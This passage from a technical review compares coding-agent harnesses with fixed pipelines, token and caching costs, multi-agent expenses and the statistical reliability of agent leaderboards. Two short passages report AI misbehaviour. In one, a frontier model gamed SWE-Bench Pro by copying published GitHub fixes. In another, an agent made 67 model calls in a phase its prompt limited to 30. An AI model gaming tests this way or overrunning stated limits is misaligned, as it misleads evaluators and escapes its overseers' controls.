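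Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the harness directly in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their benchmark has 642 tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the reference solutions often change several files. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in two larger harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, which add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap, in points |
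|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.) The choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. For some models, the harness had a larger effect on the number of tokens used than on success.

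A model that solves 96% of the tasks has little room to do better in another harness, so these figures may understate how much the harness matters on harder work. The pattern was similar on the benchmark's 51 especially hard tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32.

Larger differences appear where scores are lower. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) proposes a harness in which GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 67.4%, 6.3 points more than in Claude Code and 8.3 more than in mini-SWE-agent. The comparison may favor the new harness, since it comes from the paper that introduces it. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 mini with nine sets of prompts, procedures and tools on problems from two projects in SWE-bench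 Verified. Scores ranged from 52.1% to 60.2% on one project and from 54.5% to 63.6% on the other. Judging by the percentages, the second range is a difference of five problems out of 55.

All of these comparisons are between agents. They show that a strong model needs little help from an elaborate agent harness, but they don't test how it would do in a pipeline like Agentless.

### Better models, more practice or harder tasks?

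On the same 300 problems, GPT-4o did better in Agentless and Claude Haiku 4.5 later did better as an agent, so harder tasks did not cause the reversal. More elaborate agents did not cause it either, since mini-SWE-agent is far simpler than SWE-agent. Harder tasks may still widen the gap, because Agentless keeps only three files with its standard settings and so cannot make a repair that requires changes to four.

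That leaves better models and more practice, which are hard to separate in commercial models because their developers work on both at once. SWE-agent's score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain may come from better code understanding, better tool use, or both. General ability clearly matters, since pipelines improved too. A later version of DeepSeek R1 reached 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a pipeline, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

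The open models provide the clearest evidence that practice matters. Training on agent runs raised Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33 points without improving its programming in general. That is more than the 27-point gap between Agentless and mini-SWE-agent with Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Practice alone could therefore produce a gap that large, at least in a model that starts with almost no practice.

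Some of the agents' gains may not be real. An agent with internet access can look up the developers' published fix, but a model inside Agentless cannot. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

### The missing comparison

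The most capable model in a published comparison of Agentless with an agent on the same problems is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Researchers now mostly compare agents with other agents. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, but its baselines are mini-SWE-agent and another agent. Parts of the Agentless pipeline remain in newer systems such as *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which runs agents through set phases and tests each agent's patch with the tests the others wrote.

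Repeating the old comparison on SWE-bench Verified would provide little evidence, because the best systems solve nearly all the solvable problems and the models may have seen the published fixes in training. Dan and colleagues write that the benchmark can no longer measure frontier models, a conclusion OpenAI reached earlier in 2026. Its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, also had serious faults, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected set in Claude Code. A pipeline could at best match that score, so a comparison on this set could show that the pipeline solves fewer tasks or costs less, but not that it solves more.

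A fair test would need harder tasks, no access to published fixes, the same number of candidate patches for the pipeline and the agent, and a pipeline designed for current models. Agentless shows the model a few short passages of code because GPT-4o could handle only a limited amount of text at once. A pipeline built today could let the model read whole files or large parts of a project before choosing where to edit.

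## What does a loop cost in tokens, money and time?

An agent that resends its whole history on every turn can easily read 20 times as many tokens as a short pipeline. Prompt caching, in which the provider charges less for text it has already processed, usually reduces the agent's price to a few times the pipeline's. Running time depends more on how much the model writes, how long the tools take and whether the calls have to wait for one another, so a system can cut most of its tokens without running much faster.

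### How the tokens add up

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of B tokens, and every turn adds a tokens to the context, counting both the model's message and the tool's result. The first call reads B tokens, the second reads B + a, and the third reads B + 2a. Over n turns, the input totals

nB + a·n(n − 1)/2

The first term covers the starting prompt, which the model reads n times. The second covers everything added during the loop and grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

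An agent that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and adds 1,500 tokens per turn reads 385,000 tokens over 20 turns. Rereading the prompt each turn accounts for 100,000 of these, and rereading the added tokens accounts for 285,000. If the agent takes 40 turns, the total rises to 1.37 million. A chain of four separate calls with 5,000 tokens each reads 20,000.

This growth comes from keeping the history, not from letting the model choose its steps. If code made the same 20 calls but sent only the starting prompt and the latest result each time, the input would total 128,500 tokens. A check-and-retry loop's input grows the same way as an agent's if the loop keeps every failed attempt in the context. The difference is small in short runs, which is partly why Deja's agents used only 1.8 to 3.2 times as many tokens as the loop.

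Measurements fit the formula fairly well. For the CLI-Tool-Bench benchmark, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 94 command-line programs from scratch in two harnesses. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 1.5 times as many steps in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent and read 2.5 times as many input tokens. If input tokens grew with the square of the number of steps, it would have read 2.4 times as many.

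The harness also affects how much text the model reads at each step. Kimi K2.5 took about the same number of steps in both harnesses (47 and 49) but read 3.9 times as many tokens in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent. Its programs still passed fewer tests in OpenHands, 36% compared with 51%.

### What caching saves

Providers commonly charge a tenth of the normal input price, or less, for tokens read from a cache. In the 20-turn example, full price applies to the 5,000 tokens of the starting prompt and the 1,500 new tokens on each of the 19 later turns, 33,500 in all. The other 351,500 tokens come from the cache and, at a tenth of the normal price, cost as much as 35,150 full-price tokens. The total is equivalent to 68,650 full-price tokens, about 18% of the cost without caching.

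| Arrangement | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate calls | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 calls, each with only the latest result | 128,500 | 43,000 |
| 20 turns with the full history | 385,000 | 68,650 |
| 40 turns with the full history | 1,370,000 | 194,150 |

Caching thus reduces the agent's disadvantage against the four calls from 19 times to 3.4 times.

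These figures leave out two costs. One is the surcharge some providers add for storing text in the cache. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) used list prices for Claude Opus 5 of $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $6.25 for input written to the cache, $0.50 for cache reads and $25 for output. The surcharge raises the 20-turn bill from 68,650 to about 77,000.

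The other cost is output, which is five times as expensive per token as fresh input at these prices. If the model wrote 300 of the 1,500 tokens added on each turn, its 6,000 output tokens would cost as much as another 30,000 fresh input tokens. The four separate calls would also have output charges.

The saving from caching can be close to the full discount. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer who used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days. The cache hit rate was 99.3%, and caching lowered the cost by 88.6%, to $0.57 per million tokens.

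### Why deleting old text can raise the bill

A cache covers only an unchanged beginning of the prompt. If the harness deletes or edits a passage, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, worked out when a deletion is worthwhile. Let c be the price of a cached token relative to a fresh one, D the number of tokens deleted, S the number that follow them, and R the number of calls still to come. Deleting saves money if

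R·c·D > (1 − c)·S

Suppose the harness deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but reprocessing the next 5,000 at full price costs an extra 4,500. The deletion breaks even after 45 more calls, and most runs end sooner.

Yang and colleagues tested a common method that hides all but the ten latest tool results. Once an agent has more than ten, hiding older results changes the earlier text and breaks the cache on every turn. On 201 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the method raised costs by 116% with Qwen3.6-27B and 87% with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Without a cache discount, the same runs would have cost 19% and 25% less than runs with nothing hidden, so token counts alone would make the method look like a saving.

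Hiding old results in batches, and only when the inequality indicates a saving, avoided most of the extra cost, but it still cost 2% to 3% more than leaving the context alone. With Qwen3.6-27B, it would have saved about 3% if the agent had otherwise behaved exactly as before, but the agent reread some of the hidden material. The method saved 13% with GLM-4.7-Flash, which averaged 171 steps per run, so each deletion reduced the cost of many later calls.

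Adding text raises the cost, since it is billed again on every later call. Yang and colleagues gave agents up to 1,000 lines of code that a search program had selected as relevant. The agents then ran 18% to 34% fewer reading and search commands, but in the main experiments their runs cost 33% to 42% more, and they did not fix measurably more bugs. When the researchers instead pointed the agents to the likely places and showed only three functions in full, runs cost about the same as when they gave no code.

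Cached text also expires. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates Anthropic's storage charge at its five-minute rate. An agent's history may therefore expire from the cache during a ten-minute wait for a simulation. If this happened just before the last turn of the 20-turn example, it would add the equivalent of 28,800 full-price tokens, more than the total for the four-call chain.

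### Where the money goes in real sessions

The cache supplied 91% of the input in the 20-turn example, and measured shares are slightly higher. Yang and colleagues cite a collection of 8,058 real sessions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed one engineer's ten weeks of Claude Code use, which came to 0.99 billion tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) covers 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software bugs. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) covers 693 runs of agents that design and test electrical equipment in simulators.

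| Workload | Input read from cache | Output as share of tokens | Output as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,058 coding sessions | 95.6% | about 0.3% | 11% |
| One engineer, ten weeks | 95.1% | 0.4% | about 10% |
| Kimi K3 on five bugs | 96.3% | 2.7% | 51% |
| Power-electronics agents | 94.9% | 1.0% | no price per token |

(The 0.3% follows from the shares of cost in the first row. The engineer's 10% assumes Anthropic's relative prices and a single model throughout.)

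Output's share of the bill varies far more than the cached share of input. In the long coding sessions, rereading cached text was the largest expense, at 59% of actual bills in the first collection. In Smékal's runs, output cost more than all the input, probably because the runs were shorter and two of the three settings had the model reason at length. Shortening the context can therefore save much more in one system than in another.

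Much of the text that agents reread has nothing to do with the current task. In the engineer's sessions, the cached context grew 5.3-fold from the start of a session to its end but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of it was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for each task would have used about 60% less energy. This assumes that the agent would have made the same calls, although it might have had to reopen some files in a new session. A fixed pipeline normally avoids carrying over text from earlier tasks because its code builds each prompt from scratch.

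Costs are easy to underestimate when one agent delegates work to others. In the same sessions, the main log included only the last call of each delegated task, so it recorded about a tenth of the tokens those tasks used.

### How much does the bill vary?

A programmer can calculate the maximum cost of a fixed pipeline in advance from the number of calls and the token limit on each. An agent's cost depends on how many turns it takes, which varies from run to run.

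Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Smékal's repeated runs had a typical spread of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of them should fall within a factor of 1.34 of the average. Four runs with that spread would usually differ by a factor of about 1.8, which agrees well with the typical twofold difference that Bai and colleagues found.

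More expensive runs were not much more likely to succeed. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Most models also used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2.

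A token limit can stop such runs, but a tight one can also make good runs fail. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build simulation models of power converters, devices that change one form of electrical supply into another. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs and returned the empty template unchanged in 26. With a limit of 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. Agents normally cannot see how much of their token budget they have used. When the harness added this figure to every tool result, the limit cut off 2 of 16 runs, compared with 10 of 24 without it, but the success rate did not change significantly.

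#### Does a fuller specification save money?

A more detailed description of the task lowers the average cost but does not make the cost more predictable. Smékal wrote a full specification for each of the five bugs, with requirements, edge cases and worked examples of the correct behaviour, and then removed parts of it. Cutting the specification down to a short account of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7% on average, and by 13% to 115% depending on the bug. The agent still fixed about as many bugs, but it took more turns. Spending still varied about as much between repeated runs.

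Concrete examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its length. Removing the worked examples added 7% to the number of turns, while removing the list of success criteria, which stated the same requirements in general terms, had no measurable effect. At the lowest reasoning setting, the raw output of a failing test was the cheapest prompt for four of the five bugs. The reasoning setting affected cost more than any of the prompts did. Runs averaged 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest.

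One trial run is a better guide to cost than the model's own forecast. In Bai and colleagues' study, the models underestimated their token use, and their forecasts correlated weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). Smékal used one 11-cent run to predict what a new bug would cost with other prompts and settings. The median error was 36%, compared with 161% for a prediction based only on the other bugs. These error rates are rough because the study covered only five bugs.

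### When several workers cost more than one

Dividing a job among several agents keeps each one's history short, but every agent has to read the background material. Dhruv and colleagues measured the result on MCFM, a large particle-collision simulator that they are translating from Fortran to C++. Both arrangements used Claude Code with Opus 5 and started from the same code.

In the multi-agent workflow, one agent chose files that did not depend on each other, many agents translated them in parallel, and another merged and tested the results. In the simpler loop, one agent translated files and a second reviewed the work, for at most five cycles. Each took 69 minutes to complete the same 15 files. The workflow cost $43.68 and the loop cost $17.76, or about 40% as much. The files were small compared with the material an agent had to read before translating one, so most of the parallel agents'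 cost came from reading the same material repeatedly.

By the token formula, whether dividing the work saves money depends on how much background each agent needs. Suppose four agents with no shared cache take five turns each, instead of one agent taking 20. If each agent starts with 5,000 tokens of background, the bill falls from the equivalent of 68,650 full-price tokens to 55,600, because no agent builds up a long history. If each starts with 20,000, the bill rises from 112,150 to 139,600. The two arrangements cost the same at about 10,000 tokens of background per agent, before counting any extra turns to merge the results.

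The 40% figure probably understates the loop's cost relative to the workflow, because Claude Code had kept notes from an earlier run that helped the loop skip a difficult folder. A second loop without the notes cost $24.50 for 13 files, or 65% of the workflow's cost per file. The workflow ran only once with Opus 5 in every role.

CodeScribe, the researchers' own program, was cheaper still. In three runs with Opus 5, it completed 12 to 15 files for $12.87 to $15.69, in 38 to 43 minutes. It used the same pattern of one author and one reviewer, but its code blocked any call beyond the limits. The Claude Code loop had its limits only in the prompt, and one of its agents made 67 model calls in a phase that was supposed to stop at 30.

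### Why time does not follow tokens

The time for a run is approximately

output tokens ÷ writing speed + time to read new input + time spent waiting for tools

Cached input adds little to any of these terms, which is why the single agent in the scheduling study by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues used 37 times as many tokens as the direct call but took only 1.8 times as long.

*TraceCAD* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse, a large saving in tokens but a small one in time. In this system, agents write programs that build 3D models of mechanical parts. The system records which step of a program produced a fault and tries small repairs to that step, instead of resending everything or rewriting the whole program. On 200 parts, with GPT-5.4 in both systems, it used 88.4% fewer tokens than a rival agent, CADDesigner, but took only 14.3% less time.

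TraceCAD uses part of the time it saves to check its repairs. It runs each candidate repair, draws the part from six directions and has a model compare the pictures with the request. Most of this takes time but adds little text to the context. In a separate test with Gemini models, removing the visual check shortened the average run from 241 to 209 seconds, but the parts matched their references less well. Removing the search for small local repairs increased token use by 32% and time by 63%, because the system then needed twice as many attempts.

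#### Slow models and slow simulators

Li and colleagues broke down the time an agent spent on two engineering tasks. In the first, it built a converter model in Simulink, where simulations finished in seconds. In the second, it located a fault in an electrical network using PSCAD, a slower simulator. They compared a language model running on a small local computer with a cloud model, gpt-6.1-sol.

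| | Converter, local | Converter, cloud | Fault location, local | Fault location, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 80 min | 3 min | 177 min | 11 min |
| Model working | 77 min | 2 min | 152 min | 3 min |
| Waiting for tools | 2.4 min | 0.5 min | 25 min | 7.5 min |
| Output tokens | 102,300 | 6,200 | 142,300 | 7,200 |

On the converter task, the local model took much longer than the cloud model, mainly because it generated 16 times as many tokens, about three quarters of them reasoning. It also generated tokens at only 40% of the cloud model's speed. A faster computer alone would not have closed the gap, and part of the difference comes from comparing two different models.

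On the fault-location task, the cloud model spent more than twice as long waiting for tools as it did working, so a faster model would have saved at most three minutes. The local agent ran 24 simulations that took 64 minutes in total, but it waited only about 25 minutes because it ran simulations in the background while it kept working. A fixed pipeline can do the same if its programmer knows which later steps do not need the simulation results.

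Waiting for a simulator can be well worth the time. When the local agent chose a controller's settings in a single attempt, it met the specification in 3 of 160 runs. When it saw the simulated result of each proposal and changed one setting at a time, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Li and colleagues did not test repeated proposals without the simulated results, so some of this gain may come from the extra attempts.

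#### Running candidates in parallel

An agent's turns must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result, while independent candidates can run at the same time. If a model call takes ten seconds and a check takes five, 20 turns take five minutes, but 20 candidates generated and checked in parallel take about 15 seconds. Blind resampling therefore has a speed advantage that token counts don't show, even when revision solves as many tasks.

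That advantage disappears if the candidates have to share scarce equipment. The PSCAD computer had one licence and ran one simulation at a time, each taking 10 to 170 seconds, so twenty candidates would have queued for between three minutes and almost an hour. On one network study, the cloud agent ran 342 simulations and took 178 minutes.

A local model is a shared resource too, though a more flexible one. When Li and colleagues ran four agents at once on the same small computer, it produced 2.6 times as much text in total as with one agent. Each agent therefore ran at about 65% of the speed it would have alone, but the computer used 60% less energy per token.

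## How should a quality gain be weighed against its cost?

How much a quality gain is worth depends on what happens to wrong outputs. If a checker rejects them and the system can try again, the system with the lowest cost per correct result is usually the best choice. If wrong outputs reach people, or if the system never solves some tasks, errors and engineers' time can cost far more than the model, so a system that uses many more tokens may be cheaper overall. Many published differences in accuracy are also too small to show which system is better.

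### Three measures

The cost per correct result is the average cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, explain the reasoning behind it. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the first success takes 1/s attempts on average. A system that costs C per attempt therefore spends

C / s

on each success. The ratio is infinite for a task the system never solves, so Erol and colleagues also compare it with the cost of paying an expert. This measure suits a system that can keep trying until a reliable checker accepts an output.

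Someone deciding whether to upgrade from system 1 to a more accurate system 2 needs the extra cost per extra correct result,

(C₂ − C₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

which they can compare with the value of one more correct result.

The accuracy-cost frontier helps narrow systems to a shortlist. It excludes any system if another is more accurate and costs no more, or costs less and is at least as accurate.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared five ways of running an agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows averages over three runs on 1,015 GSM8K problems, for which the agent had a calculator.

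| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.7% | 3,720 | 4,914 |
| One run, then a review of the answer | 85.9% | 4,752 | 5,531 |
| Up to seven runs, with a critique after each | 84.7% | 5,676 | 6,702 |
| Three runs and a vote | 79.2% | 11,434 | 14,443 |
| Three runs, merged by another model call | 87.7% | 13,945 | 15,909 |

A single run uses the fewest tokens per correct answer. But adding the review gives ten more correct answers per hundred problems, using about 10,100 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, so the review is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than those tokens cost.

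Merging three runs gains another 1.8 points over the review, using about 511,000 tokens per extra correct answer. Compared with a single run, the figure is only 85,000 tokens, but it looks lower because it includes the gain from the review, which provides most of the improvement with far fewer tokens. It is therefore best to compare each system with the one just below it in token use on the frontier.

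The other two methods are off the frontier because the review is cheaper and more accurate. The method with critiques fell short even though it had the unfair advantage of stopping as soon as its answer matched the answer key. A real user would not have the key.

The ranking changes with the task. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the review added only 0.9 points, while voting added 6.1 points for three times the tokens. Many of the failures Simhadri inspected came from repeated searches that never found the right facts, and reviewing the same run cannot supply the missing facts.

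The number of extra tokens needed to solve each additional task can also rise suddenly. In *Efficient Agents* (2025), a team at the phone maker OPPO varied the maximum number of steps a GPT-4.1 agent could take on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks. When the limit rose from four steps to eight, the agent solved 18 more tasks, using about 760,000 extra tokens for each. When it rose from eight to twelve, the agent used almost 12 million extra tokens and solved one more task, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

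### Systems that cost more and do no better

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued early on that accuracy means little without cost. They reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added simple baselines. One baseline called the model again whenever a program failed the example tests, up to five times, and raised the temperature slightly on each attempt. None of the agents was significantly more accurate than this baseline, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

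Kapoor and colleagues also point out that one can mix two systems by sending each task to one of them at random. In Simhadri's test on GSM8K, sending half of the problems to the review method and half to the merging method would solve 86.8% of them, using about 9,350 tokens per problem. A new method that uses as many tokens would have to score higher than that to be worth using.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1. Each system ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks.

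| System | Correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |

AutoGen, LLM-Debate and ChatEval are off the cost-accuracy frontier. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was less accurate. In one run on GSM8K, its agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones.

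Moving from Jarvis to the single agent takes a little over 200,000 more tokens per extra correct answer, as does moving from the single agent to EvoAgent. Anyone who finds the first upgrade worthwhile at that rate therefore has the same reason to make the second, provided their tasks resemble this mixture. The mixture matters a lot because about 65 of EvoAgent's 101 extra correct answers came from a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles. On GAIA, EvoAgent solved two fewer tasks than the single agent and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

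### Pricing errors, reviews and delays

A frontier cannot choose between the systems on it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose choosing by putting a price on each error, each second of delay and each missing answer, and adding these to the cost of the model. Engineering work also needs terms for building the system and reviewing its outputs. The expected total cost per task is then

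F/N + C + w·t + r·h + u·E + v·A

where

- F is the cost of building the system, and N is the number of tasks it will handle
- C is the cost of the model and tools per task
- t is the waiting time in minutes, and w is the price of a minute
- r is the share of outputs that a person reviews, and h is the cost of a review
- u is the share of tasks that end in a wrong result nobody notices, and E is the cost of each one
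- v is the share of tasks that end without a usable result, and A is the cost of finishing one by hand

The cost of building a pipeline favours using one for work that repeats often. If a programmer spends $2,000 building a pipeline that saves 40 cents per task compared with a ready-made agent, it pays for itself after 5,000 tasks. For a few dozen tasks, the agent is cheaper.

The price of an error, E, is usually the hardest to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson multiply the loss from a harmful event by the chance that an error leads to it. For medical diagnosis, they put the cost of a malpractice suit at $500,000 and the chance that an error leads to one at about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333 per error. This figure includes only the doctor's legal costs, not the harm to the patient.

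The price of waiting can matter as much. Zellinger and Thomson found that, if waiting was free, reasoning models were the better choice on hard mathematics questions once an error cost more than one cent. When they priced waiting at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10, because reasoning models are slower.

### A worked example: scheduling scripts

In the study of production scheduling by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, the direct call used far fewer tokens than the two agent arrangements but was right much less often, so the comparison depends heavily on the measure chosen.

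| | Direct call | One agent | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 12,000 | 440,000 | 730,000 |
| Correct as written | 14.8% | 33.3% | 59.3% |
| Tokens per correct script | 81,000 | 1.32 million | 1.23 million |
| The same, weighted by price | 350,000 | 1.53 million | 1.43 million |
| The same, with caching | 350,000 | 505,000 | 471,000 |

The fourth row counts each output token as five input tokens, in line with typical prices. This narrows the gap because 96% of the agents' tokens were input, while most of the direct call's tokens were output. The last row also assumes that a cache supplied 90% of the agents' input at a tenth of the price. The direct call's advantage over the two-stage arrangement shrinks from a factor of 15 to about 1.3.

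Even then, the direct call has the lowest cost per correct script. But this is an average over six problems, and the results differ widely between them. The table shows how many of nine scripts were correct.

| Problem | Direct call | One agent | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling line | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Machining workshop | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Injection moulding | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Warehouse, basic | 4 | 4 | 7 |
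| Warehouse, limited stock | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Warehouse, two vehicles and two robots | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the direct call's correct scripts were for the basic warehouse. It failed all nine attempts at the machining workshop, which the two-stage arrangement solved every time, though nine failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. All nine failures came from coding errors, not mistakes in the mathematics. Every arrangement failed on the hardest warehouse problem, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have increased the cost with little benefit.

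Using the cost per correct script also assumes that someone can tell which scripts are correct. The researchers checked results against reference answers, which a factory would not have. In this study, accepting every script that ran to the end and reported a result would have worked well, since 58 of those 59 scripts were right. After the researchers repaired the coding errors, 129 scripts reported a result, and eight were wrong. A loop that repairs visible errors may therefore let more hidden errors through.

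#### Adding the engineer's time

Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues estimate that a script costs roughly $0.30 to $1 at list prices. Suppose a script costs $0.10 with the direct call, $0.50 with the single agent and $1 with two stages. Suppose also that waiting costs $1 a minute, reviewing a script that reports a result costs $10, and finishing one that fails visibly takes $50 of an engineer's time. The table gives the average costs per script.

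| | Direct call | One agent | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Waiting | $2.40 | $4.30 | $6.20 |
| Review | $1.70 | $3.30 | $5.90 |
| Finishing failed scripts | $41.70 | $33.30 | $20.40 |
| Total | $45.90 | $41.40 | $33.50 |

The two-stage arrangement is now the cheapest, and the model accounts for only 3% of its total cost. This ranking depends mainly on how long it takes to finish a failed script. If finishing one cost less than about $21, the direct call would be cheaper than two stages. An engineer who knows the solver well might work quickly enough for that, because scripts with coding errors had fewer than two each on average, and five common mistakes accounted for more than half of the errors.

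The table leaves out unnoticed errors because there is too little data to estimate them. None of the 54 two-stage scripts reported a wrong result, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. At that rate, if each such error cost $1,000, they would add $54 per script, more than all the other costs combined.

Another option is to repeat the direct call. Based on its success rates for the six problems, five attempts would solve about 43% of tasks and 16 attempts about 61%, close to the 59% that the two-stage arrangement solved in one run. One two-stage run costs about as much as 16 direct calls without caching, but only five with the caching assumed above. These figures are rough because each success rate comes from nine scripts written by three different models.

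### How reliable are published rankings?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, and gives an accuracy-cost frontier for each benchmark. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks, and o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Each additional task solved by using GPT-5 instead of o4-mini therefore cost about 36 times o4-mini's average cost per solved task. If the three-point lead was due to chance, the extra spending did not improve accuracy.

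*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records and found that this uncertainty is common. The frontiers of seven benchmarks had 35 steps from one run to the next more expensive one, and for 27 of those steps, the data were not enough to show that the more expensive run was more accurate.

Small benchmarks are a large part of the reason. Srinivasan and Menzies used a paired test, which counts only the tasks that one system solved and the other did not. If the systems were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. When all m of them favour the same system, the p-value is

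2 × (1/2)^m

If one system solves every task the other solves plus five more, the p-value for the difference is 0.063. With six more, it is 0.031. The smallest gap that can be significant is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points on the 48 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies used. In practice, each system usually solves some tasks that the other does not. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap would have to be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

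The best run on those 48 tasks cost $170.78 and solved seven more bugs than a run that cost $34.16. That is about $19.50 for each extra bug, but the difference in bugs solved was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two systems may still differ in ways that matter, because the data from this benchmark could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of pairs of runs.

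Published costs can be wrong too. The leaderboard listed one run at $489.29, 11.7 times the $41.76 that Srinivasan and Menzies calculated from its token records, apparently because the log counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 appeared five times too expensive because the leaderboard used prices from before a price cut. Such large errors were the exception, as the median published cost matched the recalculated one.

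### A protocol for a fair comparison

Four arrangements are enough to separate the effects of extra attempts, feedback and control.

| Arrangement | Compare it with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | One call | Extra attempts |
| Check-and-retry loop | Blind resampling | Feedback |
| Agent | Check-and-retry loop | Control by the model |

All four arrangements should use the same model version, task description, documentation and output format. The last three need the same checker, and the loop and the agent should receive the same messages from it. If the agent can search for information or edit single lines, the loop needs an equivalent. A separate test that none of the four can access should evaluate the final outputs.

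#### Matching the budgets

Each arrangement should have the same budget in money, and testing several budgets is worthwhile because the ranking can change with the budget. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared a single call with a pipeline that planned, answered, checked and repaired, using GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about company finances. It counted each input token as 0.17 output tokens to match the prices. Before every call, the harness counted the prompt's tokens, reserved the maximum output and refused the call if the total would exceed the budget.

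With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 18% of the questions correctly and the pipeline only 0.1%, because planning left the pipeline too few tokens for an answer. The pipeline led by 24% to 20.6% with 1,500 tokens, and by about 44% to 40% with 42,000.

But the single call and the pipeline may have spent different amounts under the same limit. The single call could use a larger budget to read more source material, but it never made a second attempt, so some of the pipeline's lead may come from its extra attempts.

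#### Repeating the runs

One run of each system is rarely enough to measure a quality gain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

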